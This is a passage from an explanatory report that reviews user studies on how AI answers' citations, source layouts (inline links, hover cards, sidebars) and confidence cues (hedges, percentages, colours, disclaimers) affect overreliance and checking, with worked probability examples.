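| Accepted a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
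| Accepted a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |

Sources reduced overreliance by 10 percentage points without an explanation and by about 6 with one. They also made people more likely to accept right answers. This is the strongest evidence that citations can do more than reassure people, because if sources had only made Theta seem more authoritative, people should have accepted more of its wrong answers too.

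Still, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources. The questions were unusually hard, because the researchers had chosen ones that most people in a pilot study got wrong. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. In written comments, 45 participants said they had not followed Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources, and 29 said they had not followed it when Theta gave no sources.

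Explanations sometimes made errors easier to catch even without a source. In the Brazil example, Theta's wrong answer was "yes", but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People accepted 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves in this way, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had such contradictions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

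### What opening a source achieved

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one source for every question that had any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any.

These figures give a rough estimate of d in the cost-benefit inequality, the chance that a check would find the error. If the two groups were otherwise alike, 75.8% of those who opened a source would have accepted the wrong answer without doing so. The check changed the outcome for 12.8 points of that 75.8:

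**d = (0.370 − 0.242) ÷ (1 − 0.242) = 0.17**

People who opened a source also spent about 62 seconds longer on the question. At the 9% error rate used in the museum example, a check that takes this long and finds 17% of errors is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than about 68 minutes of the reader's time (62 seconds ÷ (0.09 × 0.17)). Many people who ignore citations on minor questions may therefore be acting sensibly.

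The estimate could be wrong in either direction, because people decided for themselves whether to click. Those who did may already have been more careful, or they may have opened sources on the questions they found hardest. Being observed also seems to matter. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

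The table can also be used to estimate how often people would be right overall if the AI were right with probability p:

- **Sources only:** 0.734p + 0.318(1 − p)
- **Explanation and sources:** 0.799p + 0.231(1 − p)

People do equally well with both and with sources alone when the AI is right about 57% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than that, they do better with both, even though they catch fewer errors. If the AI is right 91% of the time, they would be right 75% of the time with both and 70% with sources alone. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 91% of the time, so underreliance can greatly reduce accuracy, though people might reject fewer right answers on easier questions or from an AI they knew to be accurate.

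Newer experiments also suggest that citations help when people can easily inspect the evidence. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people judged claims a chatbot had made about a dataset. The citations opened a window showing the steps of the analysis and their results. Compared with no explanation, citations tended to make right claims seem more accurate and wrong ones less accurate. For wrong claims, citations also worked better than showing the code, probably because the window was easier to follow. The experiments didn't measure whether people acted on the claims.

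### How often citations support the answer

Kim and colleagues used mostly accurate sources, but real AI answers often cite pages that don't support their claims. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search engines and research tools, found that citation accuracy in the research tools ranged from 40% to 80%. Many statements had no support in any of the listed sources.

A bad citation can look fine at a glance. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tests separately whether a citation's link works, whether the page is on topic, and whether its facts match the claim. When research tools searched more extensively, the factual accuracy of their citations fell, while more superficial measures of citation quality stayed about the same. A reader who opens a link and sees a page on the right subject may therefore be reassured without having confirmed the claim.

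The startup Oumi used a language model to judge whether the pages linked in Google's AI Overviews supported each sentence of the overview. The Decoder reports that the links did not fully support 37% of correct AI Overviews when Google used its Gemini 2 model, and 56% when it used Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% over the same period, according to Particle News. The share of AI Overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to 40% (0.91 × 0.44).

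An AI Overview fails the test if even one sentence is unsupported, so this doesn't mean that most sentences lack support. If an AI Overview has eight sentences and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, the chance that at least one is unsupported is about 57% (1 − 0.9⁸). Someone who needs only the museum's opening date may find that the links support that sentence, even if they don't support another.

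Unsupported sentences are also a poor guide to whether the main answer is wrong. Suppose that every wrong AI Overview lacks full support, along with 56% of the correct ones. Then:

**chance of error if support is incomplete = 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.91 × 0.56) = 0.15**

Finding an unsupported sentence in an answer would raise the chance that the answer is wrong from 9% to 15%. A reader who rejected every answer with an unsupported sentence would reject nearly six correct answers for each wrong one. It would be better to look for another source, but that makes the check take longer.

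Even readers who open the websites Google cites may not learn whether the answer is correct. The Decoder reports that among 5,380 sources in Oumi's audit, Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth. If a Facebook post gives the same date as the AI Overview, the reader knows that the citation is accurate, but the date could still be wrong.

### Why the experiments point in different directions

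The three main experiments don't contradict each other, because they asked people to do different things:

| | Ding and colleagues | Li and Aral | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate trust in answers to one's own questions | Rate answers on public issues | Choose the right answer to a factual question |
| Sources | Relevant or random | Google's references, some with one invalid link | Real, relevant and mostly accurate |
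| Result with sources | More trust | Slightly more trust | Fewer wrong answers accepted, more right ones accepted |

Trust ratings and the number of errors caught can rise together. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources made people more confident on average, but some people still opened a source and changed their minds. Higher average trust is reasonable if most of the answers are right. Ding and colleagues did not report how many of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so we can't tell from their results whether the added trust was misplaced.

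The questions also differed. A reader can answer the question about Brazil from one page of population figures, but would need more than one page to settle whether gun control reduces crime. Opening a source is less useful for the second kind of question, and people rating an answer to it had no score to improve by checking.

Payment probably doesn't explain the difference, since all three experiments paid a fixed amount regardless of accuracy. Higher rewards could still make people use sources more, as they reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The participants who answered Theta's questions also weren't supposed to search elsewhere, so they had few alternatives. In ordinary browsing, people can search again or leave, which may partly explain the 1% click rate that Chapekis and colleagues found for cited sources.

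The effect of stakes is less clear. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% of chatbot users said they double-check answers when the subject is important or high stakes. But Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people hovered over citations across political, factual and complex questions. Those categories aren't a good measure of stakes, since a factual question can be about a drug dose or a film. A better test would vary what people lose by being wrong while keeping the question and the citations the same.

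If people can't open the sources, any effect of citations must come from reassurance. Warren and colleagues came close to testing this in a separate experiment with 5,151 US adults, who each saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some screenshots had source icons under the answer. These did not significantly raise trust compared with an answer that had no icons or confidence cues. The reassuring effect of citations may therefore be small when people see them only once, although icons in a screenshot may be less convincing than links people know they can open.

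Some AI answers mention evidence without linking to it. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, a text search found references to research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of answers, but web addresses in only 1.3%. A small manual review suggested that about a third of the references to authority were false matches, which would lower their share to roughly 21% of answers. If an answer cites "an official report" without naming it, the reader may be reassured but has no source to open.

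Users questioned answers with links more often than answers without them. Relative to accepting the answer, they were 1.7 times as likely to ask for evidence or confirmation if it contained a web address, and 1.9 times as likely to dispute it. This suggests that links don't simply stop users from doubting an answer. But chatbots may add links more often on disputed subjects, and the records don't show whether anyone opened them. The recorded share of answers with links, 1.3%, could also be too low, because some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved.

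## How the layout of sources changes their use

A chatbot that gives 1987 as the Marley museum's opening year could put a small citation number after the date, list its sources under the answer, or keep the list behind a button. Even with the same sources, some layouts make them harder to find, and some show more about a source before the reader opens it.

### The main layouts

An inline link sits in the text beside the claim it supports, often as a number, an icon or the name of a website. The other common layouts show more about each source, such as its title and a short extract. A collapsed list hides these details until the user clicks a button. A hover card shows them in a pop-up when the cursor rests on an inline link. A footer lists the sources under the answer. A sidebar puts them in a column beside the answer, and an aligned sidebar places each source level with the claim that cites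 it.

Most chatbots show references in more than one place. In the first week of July 2025, Ouyang and Narechania put 30 questions to nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and recorded how each one displayed its references. All nine had inline references. Six also used a sidebar, five a footer, and two a header above the answer.

ChatGPT averaged 9.5 references per answer and DeepSeek 2.1, while Claude gave exactly ten every time. Ouyang and Narechania think ten was probably a fixed setting. If so, Claude's long list of references was not evidence that it had researched a question especially well.

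A test with 12 students was too small and uncontrolled to show which layout works best. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates, at about 22% and 12%, but it also gave more references than most of the other systems, and the systems differed in many ways besides layout. Students often agreed with an answer without looking at any reference, even on systems with less accurate references.

### Google's redesigns

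Google has changed the links in its AI answers several times since that survey. In February 2026, it began showing groups of links in a pop-up when desktop users hovered over them, according to Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site. Google's *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* describes two more changes, from May. One puts links beside the text they relate to, so an answer about cycling the California coast might have a link to a touring guide next to the bullet point about terrain. The other gives desktop users a preview when they hover over an inline link, showing details such as the website's name or the page's title. In October, Google added more inline links and moved them higher in the answer, according to Southern's *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* (2026).

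Two changes in November affected the visibility of sources in opposite ways. *Google Placing Citation/Source Icons At Bottom Of AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google was testing moving an AI Overview's source icons from the top of the answer to the bottom, which might make sources even harder to find. Six days later, *Google AI Overviews With Unfaded Citation Cards* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the source cards to the right of AI Overviews seemed to be fully visible. They had previously been faded, and users had to click into the AI Overview to see them properly.

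Chatbots may have changed their layouts since July 2025, so the survey is a better guide to the range of designs than to how any one product looks now.

### The UK's attribution requirement

On 3 June 2026, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), imposed a legal duty on Google to make its sources clear, which came into force on 3 December. The CMA's *Notice Under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute web content clearly and accurately in features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google must also give users a clear way to reach that content. These requirements apply to whatever Google shows people in the UK, including content from foreign publishers' websites. The attribution duty doesn't cover Google's separate chatbot, Gemini, or other companies' products.

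The CMA left the layout of sources to Google, so its rule doesn't settle whether source icons belong at the top or bottom of an AI Overview. In *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA explained that people can reasonably disagree about the best approach and that a fixed design could hinder innovation. Many respondents to its consultation had asked for "prominent" attribution or a minimum standard, while Google argued that no rule was necessary. The CMA also dropped a reference in its draft guidance to content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, after Google warned that the phrase could force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources and leave publishers with fewer clicks.

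Google must also explain publicly how it decides which content to credit and how it deals with factual errors, according to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*. It doesn't have to publish an error rate, which readers could have used to judge when checking is worthwhile. The CMA considered asking for such figures but decided they could put Google at an unfair disadvantage if its competitors didn't have to publish theirs. On 24 November, Schwartz reported in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (2026) that Google had released a document on attribution and factuality in its AI search features. The subject and timing suggest Google wrote it at least partly to meet the UK requirement.

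Publishers will also learn how often their links appear in these features and how often people click them, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). They could use these figures to see whether clicks rose after a redesign. But the figures combine AI Overviews with AI Mode, and they can't show whether people clicked to check the answer.

### Visibility and proximity

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested four source layouts with 394 US adults. A fifth group saw no sources. Participants used a chatbot to research a disputed question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and then wrote an essay of at least 50 words. They had to send at least four messages and look for credible, accurate information, but they didn't have to cite anything.

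The layouts differed in two ways. Visibility is whether the reader can see a source's title, website and extract without doing anything. Proximity, which He and Liu call accessibility, is how close those details are to the claim they support. The table shows the average number of hovers per person:

| | Details away from the claim | Details beside the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden until the reader acts | Collapsed list: 3.8 | Hover card: 5.2 |
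| Always visible | Footer: 26.7 | Aligned sidebar: 24.0 |

The two layouts that showed the source details averaged about 25 hovers, and the two that hid them averaged 4.5. Placing the details beside the claim or away from it made almost no difference, as both averaged about 15 hovers.

Clicks followed a different pattern. The collapsed list had the highest average, at 0.85 clicks per person, and hover cards had the lowest, at 0.32. Most people clicked on no sources. He and Liu did not report a significance test for hovers or clicks, but a later experiment found similar patterns.

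For that experiment, He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, gave the same questions to 372 people and left out the group without sources. Participants first watched a video about their layout, and this time they had to cite at least four different sources. In every group, the chatbot gave an average of about 26 citations per conversation.

| Average per person | Collapsed list | Hover cards | Footer | Aligned sidebar |
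|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over source cards | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Hovers over inline links | 18.2 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Times they opened a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Total time reading sources | 69 s | 23 s | 41 s | 52 s |

People with the collapsed list opened sources significantly more often than people with any other layout. He and Liu suggest that the effort of expanding the list committed them to deeper reading. But about nine in ten of their clicks were on inline links, not on cards in the list. They also spent about 15 seconds each time they opened a source (69 seconds over 4.5 opens), compared with 18 to 20 seconds in the other groups. Their total reading time was longer because they opened more sources.

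Because everyone had to cite four sources, the experiment can't show how often people would check an answer voluntarily. Compared with the earlier experiment, people opened sources about four times as often with hover cards and five times as often with the collapsed list. The citation requirement is a likely reason, although the video may also have helped.

People can cite a source in an essay without reading it. People with hover cards cited 5.4 sources on average but opened sources only 1.2 times, so they must have cited most of them based on the preview or the chatbot's answer.

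### What hovers can show

Visible cards may attract more hovers simply because they take up more of the screen. A footer sits between two answers, so the cursor can pass over it while the person scrolls. In the 2026 experiment, the chat filled the left three quarters of the screen and the essay filled the right quarter. Someone moving the cursor from the essay back to the chat could cross several sidebar cards without reading any.

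This could also explain part of a finding that He and Liu interpret as checking while writing. After working on the essay, people with the sidebar went straight to hovering over or otherwise exploring a source 52% of the time, compared with 32% for people with the collapsed list.

A rough comparison suggests that many hovers over inline links were accidental, or at least not attempts to see a preview. Resting the cursor on an inline link brought up a preview with hover cards but not with the collapsed list, yet people with the collapsed list hovered slightly more often, 18.2 times compared with 16.6. Some of them were about to click a link or drag it into the essay, but even after subtracting one hover for each click and each citation made from an inline link, about ten hovers per person remain in both groups.

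Counting only hovers over cards also exaggerates the difference between layouts. If hovers over inline links are included, people with the sidebar hovered 41 times and people with the collapsed list 24 times, which reduces the difference from sixfold to less than twofold.

Hover counts can also underestimate reading, since a person can read a visible card without moving the cursor to it. Eye tracking would be a better way to compare these layouts.

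### Agreement and essay quality

In the 2025 experiment, participants rated their agreement with the topic's claim before and after using the chatbot. Agreement rose more with the sidebar than without sources. He and Liu's regression included the number of citations, and if it used the plain count, the sidebar's estimated effect was:

**change in log-odds of greater agreement = 1.89 − 0.06 × number of citations**

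The odds of a larger rise in agreement are about 3.6 times as high with ten citations as without sources, but only 1.4 times as high with 26, the average in the later experiment. This decline is uncertain because the citation term was not statistically significant.

He and Liu suggest that keeping sources in view beside the text may make an answer more persuasive. Citations alone can raise trust slightly, but the other layouts in this study also had citations and didn't significantly increase agreement. The increase in agreement could be due to chance, since it was one of twelve comparisons between a layout and no sources for knowledge, interest and agreement. Greater agreement is also not necessarily a mistake, since people may have read good evidence.

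The 2026 experiment looked at the quality of the essays. The language model GPT-5.1 scored them on six skills: combining several sources, judging the strength of evidence, addressing counterarguments, relying on facts over opinions, drawing specific conclusions and avoiding fallacies. For combining sources, the estimated difference between the sidebar and the collapsed list was:

**sidebar's advantage = −1.53 + 0.07 × number of citations**

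The sidebar did worse with fewer than about 22 citations and better with more. Its advantage was 0.36 on the model's scale at 27 citations, the average for the sidebar group, and 1.27 at 40. On the overall score for critical thinking, the sidebar started to do better at about 18 citations. He and Liu think the sidebar works as an external memory, which is more useful when people have many sources to keep track of.

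But He and Liu didn't control how many citations each person saw. Someone who asked more questions, or broader ones, would probably get more citations and might also write a better essay, though this would explain the result only if the effect were stronger with the sidebar. There was also little evidence that more citations overwhelmed people who saw the collapsed list. Their scores fell slightly as citations increased, but the decline was statistically significant for only one of the six skills, avoiding fallacies.

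The scores also don't measure whether writers caught errors. An essay could combine four sources skilfully and still repeat a false claim from the chatbot.

Layout had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot in the 2026 experiment. He and Liu conclude that designers can add friction without losing users' trust. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that people trusted the layouts equally, and people with the sidebar found the chatbot less useful when it gave few citations.

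### What a preview replaces

Google said in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it added website previews "to encourage people to click through". But in He and Liu's 2026 experiment, people clicked inline links less often when the links had previews, an average of 1.2 times compared with 4.0 times without them. The two groups also differed in whether they had a list to expand, but people rarely clicked the cards in it.

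Google's previews might still increase clicks, because they may tell the reader less than He and Liu's cards did. Those cards included an extract from the page, whereas Google's announcement mentions a website's name or title. A person who sees only a title may have to click to learn more. Hover previews also don't help people on phones, who have no cursor.

A preview can make a click unnecessary by answering the reader's question. If the card for the Marley museum shows the opening date, 11 May 1986, the reader can catch the error without leaving the page. But a preview can also reassure people without good reason. The travel blog's title would confirm that the page is about the right museum, and a reader might stop there without checking the date. He and Liu's click counts would be the same in both cases.

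A worked example shows why the content of the preview matters. Suppose that 9% of answers are wrong, and that the titles look relevant whether the answer is right or wrong. After seeing a title, the reader should still think there is a 9% chance of error. Now suppose that the preview shows a passage, and that it agrees with 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then:

**chance of error if the passage agrees = (0.09 × 0.2) ÷ (0.09 × 0.2 + 0.91 × 0.8) = 0.024**

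The chance of error falls to about 2% if the passage agrees with the answer and rises to 28% if it doesn't. Readers can therefore reasonably stop if the two agree, but they have good reason to open the page if they don't.

How much a matching passage lowers the chance of error depends on how the software chooses it. If the software searches the Wikipedia article on the museum for the passage most like its answer, it will probably show the sentence with 1987 and leave out the one with 1986. If passages agreed with 60% of wrong answers instead of 20%, a matching passage would lower the chance of error only from 9% to 7%, but it might look just as convincing. Showing more of the surrounding text, or a passage from a second source that disagrees, could reduce this problem but would give the reader more to read.

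He and Liu's experiments can't show whether extracts help people catch errors, because neither included planted errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues counted errors in their experiment with the AI called Theta, but people had to open the links to see the evidence. The experiments with a chatbot whose citations opened a window showing the steps of its data analysis come closer to testing this, but they measured only how accurate the claims seemed to people.

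A more direct test would show people the same right and wrong answers with plain links, title previews or supporting passages, and count how many right and wrong answers they accepted with each layout. Some passages should appear to support a wrong answer, as the sentence with 1987 does, because such passages are the most likely to mislead.

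## How confidence cues direct or mislead checking

A source preview gives readers evidence about a claim. A confidence cue gives only an estimate of how likely the claim is to be right, so its main use is to help readers decide what to check. If a chatbot gives 1987 as the Marley museum's opening year, its answer could include several kinds of cue:

- A verbal hedge is part of the sentence, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems to have opened in 1987".
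- A percentage puts a number on the answer, such as "60% confident".
- A coloured passage marks particular words, so "1987" might appear in red while the rest of the answer stays black.
- A standing disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", appears with every answer.

### Calibration and separation

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A chatbot that labels 200 answers "80% confident" is well calibrated at that level if 160 of them are right, and overconfident if only 120 are.

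A confidence cue can direct checking only if it separates right claims from wrong ones, and even a calibrated cue may not do this. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are right and the software labels every claim "90% confident". The labels are perfectly calibrated, but they give readers no reason to check one claim rather than another. If the software instead labeled every right claim "99%" and every wrong one "98%", the 98% labels would be wildly overconfident, but a reader who knew the pattern could find all 100 errors by checking only the claims with that label. A standing disclaimer can't show readers which claims to check because it applies equally to all of them.

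Real cues separate claims imperfectly. Suppose a cue flags 70 of the 100 wrong claims and 135 of the 900 right ones:

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Chance that a claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 135 | 205 | 34% |
| Unflagged | 30 | 765 | 795 | 4% |
| All claims | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

If every check succeeds, a reader who checks only the flagged claims makes 205 checks and finds 70 errors. The same number of random checks would find about 20. *U-Lens* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 people faced a similar problem. They could make only a limited number of checks on a long AI answer and had to choose which statements most needed checking.

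By the cost-benefit inequality, a 60-second check that always finds the error is worthwhile when a mistake would waste more than 60 ÷ q seconds, where q is the probability that the claim is wrong. This threshold is about three minutes for a flagged claim, 27 minutes for an unflagged one, and ten minutes if there are no flags. The casual reader, who would lose ten minutes to a mistake, should therefore check only the flagged claims, while the guidebook writer, who would lose two hours, should check them all.

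Two thirds of the flagged claims are correct, so a flag is a reason to check a claim, not to reject it. Deleting every flagged claim would remove 70 errors but also 135 correct statements.

### Colours that pointed to the error

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested whether colours could reduce overreliance. Participants imagined running a delivery service and chose which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length.

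In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. People with the AI tool took about half as long per choice (1.6 minutes compared with 3.4) and did about as well on four routine comparisons. On the fifth, the tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, and 47% of people with the AI tool chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with the search engine. Nobody who got the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was oddly small for a large car.

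The second experiment had 120 participants, all of whom had an AI tool. One group saw its answers in plain text. A second group saw numbers in red if the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw the remaining numbers in green. On the comparison where the tool tended to err, 26% of participants chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red only and 58% with both colours.

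The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Spatharioti and colleagues found this among participants whose first query asked for the whole comparison. Without colours, 2 of 19 asked a meaningful follow-up question on a routine comparison, and 2 of 19 did on the difficult one. With colours, 5 of 24 did on the routine comparison and 15 of 31 on the difficult one, so most of the extra questions came where the answer was wrong. The colours made no significant difference to how reliable participants thought the results were.

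But the researchers made the second attempt unusually likely to succeed. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the difficult comparison, so people could usually correct the mistake by asking the same tool again, whereas an ordinary chatbot might repeat its error. They also set up the task so that the wrong figure usually came with low confidence. The experiment is good evidence that people will follow an accurate cue when checking is easy, but it doesn't show how accurate the cues in real products are.

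### Colours that lowered trust

In the experiment that also tested references, Li and Aral showed 817 people AI answers with coloured passages. Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content, and orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. Li and Aral describe the colours as showing the model's confidence, but they assigned the colours by hand, using green for statements with valid references and orange for claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online.

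Adding colours to answers lowered trust by 0.157 points and willingness to share by 0.179 points on seven-point scales, compared with showing the same answers in plain text. Each person saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange. Trust was 0.338 points lower with only orange than with both, and willingness to share was 0.490 points lower.

Li and Aral conclude that showing confidence reduces trust whether the confidence is high or low. Their design can't establish this because no answer had only green passages. The averages also suggest that answers with both colours lost little trust. If half of the coloured answers had only orange, then:

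**effect of both colours = −0.157 + 0.5 × 0.338 = +0.01**

**effect of orange only = 0.01 − 0.338 = −0.33**

If a third of the answers had only orange, the effect of both colours would be −0.04. In either case, nearly all of the fall in trust came from answers with only orange.

Lower trust in wrong claims would be an improvement. Colours lowered trust in the two answers that Li and Aral knew contained errors, on inflation and vaccines, but also in the answers on taxes, health care and climate change. The experiment didn't ask people to look for errors, so it can't show whether the colours helped people find them.

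People spent about five fewer seconds on answers with colours and made 0.41 fewer clicks. The clicks are weak evidence about checking, because Li and Aral had removed the source links from these answers. The shorter time suggests that people may have used the colours to rate the answers quickly rather than as a reason to investigate.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

Small changes in a hedge can have large effects on how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", although the two phrases mean much the same.

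In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", with impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". They asked 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers, with source links, from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on four of the questions. Everyone could also search the web.

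In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers had a hedge. The researchers chose these answers at random, so a hedge was no guide to whether the answer was wrong. Even so, people who saw first-person hedges did better:

| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with impersonal hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

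The differences between first-person hedges and no hedges were statistically significant, while those for impersonal hedges were not. People with no AI still scored highest. Their agreement figure is how often they reached the AI's answer on their own.

A random hedge can help if it makes people consult a more informative source. In the group shown first-person hedges, people reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. They did not click the AI's source links significantly more often for hedged answers. The AI was also wrong half the time, so people had much to gain from relying on it less.

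With a more accurate AI, random hedges could do harm. Kim and colleagues estimated how often people answered correctly with and without each kind of hedge:

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

If the AI is right with probability p, a first-person hedge changes the share of correct final answers by:

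**−0.030p + 0.084(1 − p)**

Adding first-person hedges at random improves users' accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the limit is about 57%. With an AI that is right 91% of the time, a random first-person hedge would lower accuracy by 2 percentage points and an impersonal one by 9. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and people might react differently to an AI they knew to be accurate. But they show why a company can't add hedges everywhere and expect people to make better decisions.

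First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Average willingness was 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. About 21% of people who saw first-person hedges attributed them to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. Companies may therefore have a commercial reason to choose impersonal hedges, even though these do less to reduce overreliance.

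A small pilot suggests a larger effect on whether people open sources. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park had six people judge quiz answers and decide whether to click a "View Source" button. The participants clicked it for 70% of answers that included "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't, though six people are too few to be confident in the difference. The acceptance rates are also puzzling. They imply that when participants didn't open the source, they accepted about 99% of answers with an unrelated source and 62% of those with a relevant one, even though they hadn't seen either source.

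### Percentages and labels

Percentages look more precise than hedges, but readers may disagree about what they measure. Most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. One interviewee took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, and said "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

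Warren and colleagues showed people screenshots of chatbot answers and varied the confidence cue independently of whether the answer was right. Some people saw "85%" or "30%", while others saw a label, a chat bubble or wording that suggested high or low confidence. Across these formats, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. Low-confidence answers still scored well above the midpoint, although "30%", taken literally, means the answer is probably wrong.

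The interviewees preferred percentages, but answers with percentages received the lowest trust ratings of any format. After participants learned whether the answer was right, trust fell on average by 0.57 points with a high-confidence cue and 0.41 with a low-confidence one. Overconfident cues may therefore reduce trust in a chatbot somewhat, but only if users find out about its mistakes. The experiment measured impressions of a screenshot, so it doesn't show whether a percentage would lead people to check.

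### Standing disclaimers

A disclaimer could increase checking in general by reminding people that AI answers can be wrong, but it is less useful for people who already know this. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that survey respondents, many of them regular users, disliked phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred advice they could act on, such as "double-check for accuracy". The survey measured which wording people liked, and they might come to ignore even that wording after seeing it many times.

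*The Transparency Trap* (2026) examined disclaimers on information about AI, finance and medicine or wellness. Participants rated the disclaimers' influence almost equally in all three, at 3.24, 3.27 and 3.23. Trust in the AI content averaged 3.84, above the midpoint of the scale, even though the disclaimers warned that it could be inaccurate or incomplete. All three subjects had disclaimers, so the results don't show how much people would have trusted the same text without one. Some people seemed not to notice the disclaimer, while others took it as a reassuring sign of honesty. One said that it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

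### Why the experiments disagree

The main experiments differed in how well the cue tracked errors, what part of the answer it marked and whether people could investigate:

| | Spatharioti and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Li and Aral | Warren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link between cue and errors | Strong by design | None | Colours followed evidence that the researchers found | None |
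| What the cue marked | Single numbers | The whole answer | Passages | The whole answer |
| Ways to check | Ask the tool again | Source links and web search | No source links | Screenshot only |
| Main result | Twice as many correct choices on the difficult task | More correct answers with first-person hedges | Less trust | Slightly lower accuracy ratings with low confidence |

Both experiments in which cues improved decisions gave people a practical way to investigate. In the other two, people could do little in response to a cue except adjust their ratings. A fall in trust in those experiments does not rule out better checking elsewhere.

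Marking a small part of an answer can save readers effort. If an answer about a museum shows only the opening year, "1987", in red, the reader knows to check the year and can skip the address. A low score for the whole answer doesn't show which part to check. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that more detailed cues didn't necessarily help. The most detailed cues, which marked individual tokens (words or parts of words), made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Cues about the relations between things in the answer reduced link clicks and web searches, and people reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information. Cues for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

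These results seem to conflict with those of Spatharioti and colleagues, who also used token probabilities. The results may differ because that study coloured only measurements, which were what people needed for the decision. In ordinary prose, a cue based on token probabilities may highlight an unusual word in a true sentence and miss a common word in a false one.

### When "unflagged" seems to mean "verified"

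In the example of 1,000 claims, 30 errors remain among the 795 unflagged claims. A reader who thinks the software has verified those claims will treat a 4% chance of error as zero, so no loss, however large, would seem to justify a check. The guidebook writer would skip checks that take 60 seconds each and save an average of about 270 seconds (0.038 × 7,200).

A reader who checks only the 205 flagged claims finds 70 errors. Without the flags, the same reader would have found about 30 by checking 300 claims at random, or about 80 by checking 800. The flags therefore reduce the number of errors caught only for readers who would otherwise have checked more than 70% of the claims. These readers are likely to have the most to lose from a mistake.

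Errors that go unflagged may also be especially convincing. Some software estimates uncertainty by generating an answer several times and measuring how much the versions differ. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that such uncertainty scores are lowest when a model confidently repeats the same false claim. If a chatbot wrongly gave 1987 as the museum's opening year every time, the software would not flag the date. A reader who asked the chatbot again would get the same wrong year and might take that as confirmation.

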